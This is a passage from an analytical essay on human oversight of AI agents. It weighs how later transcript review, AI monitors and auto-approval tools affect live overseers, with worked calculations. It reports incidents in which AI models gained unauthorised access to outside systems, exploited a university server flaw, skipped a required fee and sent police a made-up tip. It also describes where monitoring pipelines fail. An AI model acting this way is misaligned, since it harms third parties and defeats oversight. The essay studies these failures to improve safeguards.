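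A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but the difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

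The result was weaker with professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but this doesn't establish that the feeling caused the checking, since conscientious pilots probably do both. The instruction may have added little because airline pilots already answer for their flying. Telling a developer that her decisions will be scored could likewise add little if her colleagues already read her code.

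All of these people dealt with a researcher in person, while the developer may never meet her reviewer. Wilkins removed the authority figure from the room and had forty people play a computer game with an automated partner. Half of them expected an interview afterwards, and the other half had been told that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in how much they shared and in their scores, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify themselves. However, the groups differed in whether they expected to be recorded as well as in whether they expected to be questioned. For a developer who already knows that the transcript exists, only the questioning would be new.

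### Changing how much people think is checked

A company can also vary how likely it is to check an employee's work. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) tested this in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* at a company whose employees phoned people to ask for donations. Pay rose with the number of pledges, so employees could earn more by inventing pledges. The company guarded against this by calling back some of the supposed donors.

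For the experiment, the company varied how many of the bad calls it reported back to employees but still collected the full figures for the researchers. Employees at some sites therefore believed that the checks had become laxer when they hadn't. This design solves a problem that spoils most studies of monitoring, which is that closer checking also detects more of the misconduct that was already happening.

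When the checks seemed laxer, a significant share of employees reported more false pledges. A substantial share didn't change their behavior, and how employees responded was related to how well they thought their employer treated them. An average effect of review could therefore hide the difference between overseers who adjust their effort to the audit rate and those who would do the job properly regardless.

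False pledges are deliberate, so the call-centre result applies most directly to the developer's deliberate choices, such as whether to open the list of files before approving a deletion. It applies less directly to careless approvals, which usually aren't deliberate. She can't simply decide not to overlook a wrong path in a long command. The result also suggests that announcing an audit rate isn't enough, because employees judged the rate from the findings that reached them. If the colleague reads one transcript in ten but never writes to anybody about what he finds, developers will eventually behave as if he reads none.

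### Baseball umpires under pitch tracking

Baseball provides evidence from professionals over several seasons. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind him calls the pitch a strike if it passed through an imaginary box called the strike zone, and a ball if it didn't. In the early 2000s, Major League Baseball installed a camera system called QuesTec in about a third of its parks and used it to grade umpires but not to correct their calls. The same umpires worked in parks with and without the system.

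*Strike Three* (Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues, 2011) used this arrangement to study pitches from 2004 to 2008. Umpires called fewer strikes when the pitcher's race or ethnicity differed from their own, but mainly where scrutiny was low, such as in parks without the cameras. This suggests that scoring removed a bias the umpires may not have known they had.

The finding is uncertain because Tainsky, Mills and Winfree (2015) re-examined the question and found that evidence of bias depended heavily on how they set up the statistical analysis. A bias towards some pitchers is also more like a shift in the decision threshold than a lapse of attention, so even a firm result would be weak evidence about vigilance.

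Mills (2017), in *Technological Innovations in Monitoring and Evaluation*, looked at accuracy instead. By 2009 the league was grading umpires in every park with a better tracking system, and their calls became more accurate. Part of the change came from umpires extending their strike zone downward to include more of the low pitches that the rulebook counts as strikes. Umpires also received reports on their own calls, so some of the improvement may have come from feedback rather than from knowing they would be scored. Because the system covered every park, there were no longer any unscored games for comparison.

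An umpire has a great advantage over a developer overseeing an agent, because the pitch-tracking system clearly shows whether each of his calls was right, including the pitches he called balls. Nobody can assess the developer's decision on every command that clearly.

### Doctors who know that they are on camera

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths called polyps while slowly withdrawing a camera from the bowel. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Like overseers of AI agents, doctors usually get no sign that they have missed something, and checking more carefully takes longer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

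In *The Impact of Videorecording on the Quality of Colonoscopy Performance*, Rex, Hewett and colleagues (2010) changed little except what the doctors knew. They recorded a small group of doctors without telling them, then told them about the recording and continued. Inspection time rose by 49%, and ratings of the doctors' technique rose by 31%. Knowing about the recording evidently made the doctors try harder, but this was a pilot study, and more effort does not necessarily mean better detection.

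The evidence on detection is mixed. *The Impact of Colonoscopy Quality Control Table on Adenoma Detection Rates* (Deng, Zhi and colleagues, 2016) reports that Madhoun and Tierney found no significant rise in adenoma detection when colonoscopies were video recorded. Doctors did find significantly more hyperplastic polyps, which are mostly harmless, and this is roughly what would happen if recording lowered their threshold for identifying something as a polyp.

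*Measuring the Observer (Hawthorne) Effect on Adenoma Detection Rates* (Taghiakbari, Coman and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger effect. Doctors found adenomas in 39.4% of 327 patients whose colonoscopies a research assistant watched, documented and recorded, compared with 28.3% of 360 patients whose procedures nobody observed. A lower threshold alone doesn't explain this well, because the share of patients with polyps but no adenoma was similar in the observed (23.0%) and unobserved (24.8%) groups, so the extra finds were mostly real. But patients weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, and an assistant standing in the room is a stronger reminder than a stored file.

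Deng and colleagues studied something more like a weekly transcript review. Twelve doctors at a Chinese hospital began filling in a sheet for each procedure, and once a month they received their own results publicly and compared them with everyone else's. Withdrawal took 8.3 minutes on average, up from 6.4, and detection rose. Calculated as shares of all patients, their counts show where the gain came from:

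| Share of patients with | Before | With monthly results |
|---|---|---|
| Any adenoma | 16.1% | 20.0% |
| An adenoma under 5 mm | 5.3% | 9.4% |
| A high-risk adenoma | 3.0% | 3.4% |

Small adenomas account for essentially the whole rise. Kahi and colleagues found a similar result when they tested a quarterly report card. Detection rose from 44.7% to 53.9%, but detection of the most serious growths did not change significantly. Taghiakbari and colleagues also found no significant change for those growths.

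Perhaps doctors were already finding nearly all the large, dangerous adenomas, so extra care could only reveal more small ones. Or these studies may have been too small to detect a change in the dangerous ones. In Deng and colleagues' data, the 95% confidence interval for high-risk adenomas runs from a fall of about 1.0 percentage point to a rise of about 1.8 points, and a rise that large would be more than half of the original rate. Small adenomas matter too, since they can grow. Still, a company that counts the faults its overseers catch should expect them to catch more small ones first, and should weight each fault by the harm it would have done.

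The hospital's junior doctors improved by 5.1 points and its senior doctors by 3.0, but only the juniors' improvement was statistically significant. Deng and colleagues take this as a reason to concentrate on juniors. However, the difference between the two improvements could easily be due to chance, and the counts for the two groups don't add up to the hospital's totals. It would be rash to exempt experienced overseers from review on this basis.

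### The recordings that Uber seldom watched

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and published its findings in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

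The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The operator had been glancing down at her phone throughout the trip and looked back at the road only about a second before the impact. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency among the contributing factors.

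A camera inside the car was recording the operator. Uber could have used such recordings to check whether operators were watching the road and obeying its ban on phones, but the NTSB found that it rarely did. The company had also removed the second operator from its test cars about five months earlier, and the NTSB concluded that this worsened the effects of the weak oversight.

Uber's operators thus worked with a complete record and almost no review. Anyone could in principle have watched the film of the trip and seen the phone, but an operator could look down day after day and hear nothing about it, and each day without comment was evidence that nobody was watching. A developer whose transcript files Claude Code deletes after 30 days can come to the same conclusion.

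A single crash can't show that regular review would have prevented it. The operator might have looked at her phone anyway, as many drivers do despite the law. A second person in the car might also have relaxed, as partners did in the chemical-plant experiments, although watching a television programme on a phone is harder with a colleague in the next seat. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars and began monitoring operators in real time, so it no longer relied on recordings alone.

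### Judging a decision after seeing how it ended

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This hindsight bias affects expert reviewers too. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in cases where a patient had been harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of ratings of "appropriate" fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it was changed from permanent to temporary.

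The colleague who reads the developer's transcript faces the same temptation. He knows that the directory held the only copy of last year's orders, so the warning signs in the agent's messages look obvious to him.

The bias does most damage when the reviewer reads a transcript only after something has failed. Suppose the developer gets 1,000 requests that each have a 1% chance of being faulty. If a needless stop wastes 2 minutes and a miss wastes 100, as before, she should approve any request whose chance of being faulty is below 2%, so she is right to approve them all. About ten will go wrong and lose her 1,000 minutes in total, whereas refusing all 1,000 would waste 1,980. The reviewer will see those ten approvals and none of the other 990, so all ten will look like mistakes even though each was sensible.

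This is an argument for judging the process. The colleague could ask whether she opened the list of files and checked for a backup, and he can answer that without knowing what happened next. Tetlock and Mellers set out the case that scoring people on outcomes they can't control is unfair and demoralising, and may make them avoid risks or defend bad decisions. They also warn that process scoring can become a ritual in which people put their effort into looking rigorous. For example, a developer who must write a reason for every approval can get the agent to write it.

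The score should still include outcomes. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, more than a thousand people forecast world events for ten months. Those scored on accuracy made better forecasts than those scored on their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Scoring the reasoning led people to share more useful knowledge. Scoring both gave better accuracy than scoring reasoning alone, and better sharing than scoring accuracy alone.

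Forecasts are easier to score because every question eventually gets an answer. When the developer refuses a command, nobody finds out what the command would have done. To score that refusal, the colleague would have to run the command on a copy of the files, or at least work out its effects.

### What people do for a good score

A score that counts only misses encourages needless stops, as the earlier calculation showed. Tetlock and Mellers cite experiments in which accountability made people avoid risk and ambiguity fairly indiscriminately. They also describe how analysts who have overestimated a threat defend themselves by saying they "made the right mistake", because underestimating it would have been worse. An overseer can say the same about any needless stop. Sometimes she will be right, so the reviewer has to know roughly how many needless stops are as bad as one miss.

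People also neglect work that nobody scores. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins and checked the quality of some students' work. Monitoring improved quality only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh, but it made students substantially less punctual regardless of the penalties. It didn't affect theft, and about 10% of participants stole. If a company scores only how its developers handle deletions, they may pay less attention to commands that send data out of the company.

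Some people will raise their score without improving their work. Tetlock and Mellers recount how managers at the food company Heinz, who earned bonuses only if profits rose each year, shifted the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services to keep reported profits rising. Tetlock and Mellers also expect forecasters to pad their records with easy questions. A developer scored on the share of her approvals that turn out well could raise that share by having the agent ask permission for hundreds of trivial steps.

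Choosing decisions for review at random, from both stops and approvals, removes much of the incentive for all this. The overseer can't tell which decisions will be reviewed, a needless stop is as likely to be chosen as an approval of the same kind, and most of the approvals the reviewer sees will have ended well. Random selection doesn't remove the reviewer's hindsight bias about the few that ended badly, so the blind first pass suggested earlier would still help.

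The sample has to be larger than managers might expect. The overseer in the worked example made 1,000 decisions, with 130 stops (35 of them right) and 870 approvals (15 of them misses). A one-in-ten sample would include about 13 stops and only one or two misses. If the colleague instead reviews 50 stops and 200 approvals, he will have a fair idea of how often her stops are justified and will probably find three or four misses. If he finds three, the 95% confidence interval for her total runs from about 3 misses to 38, so with 35 correct stops she could be catching anywhere from 48% to 92% of faults.

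A score based on those three misses would be mostly luck, so it would be unfair to rank developers by it. The company can reliably tell from the same sample whether she looked at what a command would do, because every approval in it provides evidence of that. To measure her hit rate, the company would have to pool many months of decisions or add seeded faults.

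## Proposals for reviewing AI agents after they have acted

A colleague needs a long time to read hundreds of a developer's decisions, and AI companies are using software for more of the checking. Some of this software checks an action before it runs, and some checks the transcript afterwards. These arrangements require different things of the live overseer, and a company that misjudges how the overseer will respond can increase harm.

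### An AI check before the action

Auto-review, which OpenAI added to its coding agent Codex in April 2026, happens before the action, though its name suggests later review. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run local commands. When it tries to do something outside the sandbox, a second AI agent decides whether to allow it. Previously the user had to decide, unless she had switched to Full Access mode, which removes the restrictions.

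*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI wanted an alternative to asking users for approval. Frequent requests pushed some people into Full Access mode. A sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had set a rule allowing every command that begins with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program. Others approved commands without fully understanding them, because they lacked expertise or were tired of reviewing.

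With Auto-review, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often. OpenAI illustrates this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would previously have interrupted the user. Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so it interrupted the user only three times.

The 99% approval rate is weak evidence that Auto-review judges well. OpenAI measured it on requests that users had approved, so it mainly shows that Auto-review's decisions match those of users whose approvals OpenAI had reason to doubt. Tests on synthetic cases are more informative. Auto-review refused 90.3% of cases in which an agent went too far, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible. If real cases are similar, about one in ten of these actions would run without any person seeing the request.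 Auto-review also does not review what happens inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues say that catching an agent that hides its intentions requires other kinds of monitoring.

Claude Code's auto mode works in a similar way, and Anthropic compared it with human overseers. The company paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Ordinary Claude Code users refuse 3% of all requests, so after 50 requests the testers may have been hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one.

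The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured. Their results therefore suggest that a vague awareness of being evaluated doesn't keep people alert, although there was no comparison group who thought they weren't being evaluated. Two other limitations are that the testers may have cared less than the developer would, because they weren't working on their own code, and that Anthropic was testing its own product.

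These testers would have added very little to the software. Auto mode caught 937 of the dangerous commands and allowed 116. Testers caught six of those 116, which would have raised the total caught to 943. If their catches had been independent of the software's, they would have caught about 16.

Both products are designed for a live overseer who is available but not watching. The few requests that still reach her may be easier to judge, because there are fewer to read and a larger share are doubtful. But she also knows that software has approved everything else, so she may relax, as students did when they inspected circuit boards after a robot. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems. So the developer is supposed to read the command before her agent deletes a directory from the live web shop.

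### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users were giving up manual approval before auto mode became the default. In a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with roughly 750 past sessions did so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

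However, experienced users interrupted the agent more often. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, reports interruptions in 5% of turns for people with around 10 sessions and around 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with new users more likely to approve each action in advance and experienced users more likely to let the agent work and step in when something needs attention.

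This strategy works only if the first bad action can be repaired. If the developer sees her agent delete the wrong directory and interrupts it, she can prevent the next deletion, but she needs a backup to recover what the agent has already deleted.

The interruption rate is encouraging because it suggests that at least some people who turn off approvals still pay attention. But it doesn't show whether they catch more faults, since people also interrupt an agent to give it more information, and experienced users may set it harder tasks. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have been unusual from the start.

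How closely people review an agent's requests may depend on what they are asked to approve. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take single actions. The two rates don't measure the same thing, since users often reject a plan because they want something different, not because they have spotted a danger. Still, reviewing a plan seems to get people thinking about what the agent will do, while approving a long series of commands may not.

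In many sessions, developers make no live decisions that later review could influence. In Anthropic's August figures, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. Later review can't make developers read these requests less carefully if they never see them, but it might persuade them to turn the requests back on, or make them feel safe leaving them off.

### People who read transcripts

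The case for later review by people is strong, but such review has serious practical problems. Passi and Singh call it "post-hoc auditing" in their July 2026 primer for the research institute Data & Society, and consider it necessary but insufficient.

The fruit-fly analysis is their clearest example in favour of later review, because checking the output alone would not have revealed that the agent had used only one fly. The late discovery did little harm because the researchers were testing the agent. Later review works best after the agent has finished but before anyone uses the result. A colleague can read the transcript before the developer's code goes live, but a review of emails the agent has already sent to customers comes too late to stop them.

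The most obvious problem is that reading logs takes a long time. A person reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to read the 7,230-word log about presidents' birthplaces. If the developer ran 20 sessions of that length each week, her colleague would spend ten hours a week reading all of them, or one hour reading a tenth of them.

Reading everything might still not be enough. Passi and Singh explain that the records are often scattered across plans, tool calls and the agent's memory, and that they may not reveal why the agent chose a tool or dropped a constraint. Some faults leave few visible signs. In another task at the biology laboratory, the agent had to label the moments when a fly's leg was on the ground. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video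 frame. The code runs without errors and the graph looks plausible, so a reviewer would have to suspect this particular mistake to find it.

Passi and Singh consider live oversight even harder than later review, because the overseer has to make sense of the same information while the agent is still working. The problems with later review are therefore not a reason for a company to rely on the live overseer instead. Passi and Singh recommend letting people click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it, and giving overseers the time, training and authority to act on what they find. Otherwise people can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. A scoring review would put the developer in this position if it marked her down for approving a script whose contents the permission request never showed.

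Storage is another constraint. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that recording every reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive for a bank. They propose recording less detail and monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily than the rest. This seems sensible, but it makes the live overseer more important wherever monitoring is light. If the web shop follows this advice, it should tell the developer how closely it will review her agent, because she might otherwise rely on a review that only the payments agent receives.

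### AI monitors that flag transcripts

AI companies have software read the transcripts first because people can't read them all. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes a process in which AI models called monitors examine transcripts from agents working inside the company and flag suspicious activity. Later filters can discard some of the flagged transcripts, and human reviewers judge the rest and decide how to respond. This is called offline monitoring because it happens after the agents have acted.

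Offline monitoring doesn't require a live overseer, but where there is one, she may misunderstand what it covers. The monitors look for signs that an agent is working against the company, such as sabotage. They might not flag an honest mistake with a directory of old orders. If the company tells the developer only that AI reads every transcript, she may assume that it would catch this mistake too.

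Every stage also has to catch a fault before anyone can repair it. If monitors flag 90% of faults, filters keep 85% of those, and human reviewers recognise 80% of the ones they see, the process finds 61% of faults (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80). If the monitors read only half of the transcripts, it finds about 31%.

People who review flagged transcripts have much the same problem as live overseers, because most of what they see is harmless. If 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain a serious fault, and the monitors flag 90 of those along with 2% of the harmless ones, the reviewers receive 2,088 transcripts. About 4% of these contain a serious fault, and reading them all at half an hour each would take more than 1,000 hours. Srikumar and Nguyen describe the same problem in cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical ones among the false alarms.

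A review of past transcripts can miss incidents if the search leaves out some of the transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests. The company found three cases of Claude gaining unauthorised access to outside systems. But the search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case there, from January. It came across that set only because it was assembling transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

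Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to Claude to review. Claude found the same four cases and no others as serious. If each of the 9.2 million transcripts had been as long as the log about presidents' birthplaces, people would have needed 4.6 million hours to read them. Only software can review agents on this scale, but a Claude model that reviews another Claude model's work may share some of that model's blind spots.

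Anthropic also checks some actions as they happen. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. That person needs to be reachable but doesn't have to watch the agent, so there is little continuous attention that the promise of later review could weaken.

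### The cost of finding out late

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved killing. It was running an automated test in which it had to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions prohibited anything destructive but not submitting forms. On a police page about the case, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description in the area at the time, although the page gave no description of a suspect.

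Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), news reports say the company told the police on 7 October, while Anthropic says 8 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable." Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the problem, so faster detection would have helped much more than faster reporting alone.

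The tip did little damage because the police website's system had marked it as spam. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that it was never forwarded to the police. If detectives had received it, they could have spent weeks on it before Anthropic found the mistake, and withdrawing the tip would not have recovered that time.

The incident shows that a complete record can go unread for more than two months. A review prompted by complaints would never have started, because police had no reason to complain about a message they hadn't seen. No account of the incident mentions a live overseer, so the incident isn't evidence that the prospect of review made anyone careless.

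Other cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) differ in how much could be repaired after a late review. One model queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee, which the company could pay afterwards. Another ran commands on a university's server through a flaw in its software. The university can fix the flaw but can't undo any disclosure of its data. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

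Even a quick review can be too slow when an agent leaks data. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026. Anyone who copied the data in that time could keep it.

After these incidents, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also built tools that blocked every case in its report when tested on them. This test was necessary but easy, because the builders already knew what the tools had to catch.

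### What European law requires

By default, Claude Code would have deleted a transcript long before the 72 days were up. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include many used for hiring or credit scoring, to record events automatically. Their suppliers and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

The Act also requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

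These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. An agent that edits a web shop's code probably isn't high-risk, so the developer's company may never have to meet these duties.

The Act assumes that live oversight and logs support each other, but it doesn't specify what share of the logs someone must read, or what live overseers should know about that review. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely too much on the system. Awareness may not help much, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that neither training nor instructions prevent this bias. A company with trained overseers and six months of logs might therefore still not know how many faults anyone catches.

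### When later review makes things worse

Suppose an overseer catches 70% of harmful actions without later review. Her company introduces review, and she relaxes and catches only 50%. The review finds 60% of the harmful actions she misses. If the company can undo all the harm that the review finds, the two checks together avert 50% + (50% × 60%) = 80% of the harm, which is better than before. If it can undo only half of that harm, they avert 50% + (50% × 60% × 50%) = 65%, which is worse than having no review.

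In general, if the overseer catches a share D of harmful actions, the review finds a share R of the rest, and the company can undo a share U of the harm it finds, the share of harm averted is

D + (1 − D) × R × U.

The table applies this to an overseer who catches 70% without review. The last column shows how far her catch rate can fall before review does more harm than good.

| Later review | Harm averted if she still catches 70% | Harm averted if she catches 50% | Review helps if she catches more than |
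|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 60%, all of it repairable | 88% | 80% | 25% |
| Finds 60%, half of it repairable | 79% | 65% | 57% |
| Finds 8%, all of it repairable | 72% | 54% | 67% |

The earlier review, in which a colleague reads a tenth of the transcripts, finds 8%. It can improve results by at most about two percentage points, and it does net harm if the overseer relaxes even slightly. A company should therefore never present such a review as a safety net. It may still be useful for scoring the overseer's work, under the conditions that make a score effective.

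Nobody has shown that overseers of AI agents would relax as much as this example assumes. A fall from 70% to 50% is a relative drop of 29%, slightly more than the 25% drop among people who monitored automation beside a partner in Cymek's 2018 experiments. People who checked first and knew that someone would check after them showed no such drop. The example also gives every harmful action equal weight and leaves out needless stops and the reviewers' time.

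The overseer and the later review avert more harm if she relaxes only over reversible actions than if she relaxes over everything. Suppose half of the harmful actions are fully reversible and the rest are irreversible. If she relaxes only over the reversible ones, she and the review avert 80% of the harm from those, and she still averts 70% of the harm from the others. The overall figure is 75%, compared with 65% if she relaxes over everything. The company can encourage this by stating in each permission request whether the action can be undone, provided that this information is reliable.

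More frequent review also helps. Suppose the repairable share of the harm starts at 100% and halves every week, and harmful actions happen evenly over time. If the overseer catches 50% of these actions and the review finds 60% of the rest, a daily review averts about 79% of the harm and a weekly one 72%. A fortnightly review averts 66%, which is worse than no review. The repairable share doesn't decline so neatly in practice, but a company that reviews transcripts every two weeks might do more good by reviewing them weekly than by reading them more thoroughly.

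All these figures depend on the overseer being good to begin with. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the developer does no better, a review that repairs 30% of the harm she misses is worth having even if she stops looking altogether. Before announcing a review, the web shop should plant faults to measure how many its developers catch. Telling them about the review risks little if they catch few, but the shop should protect their attention if they catch most.
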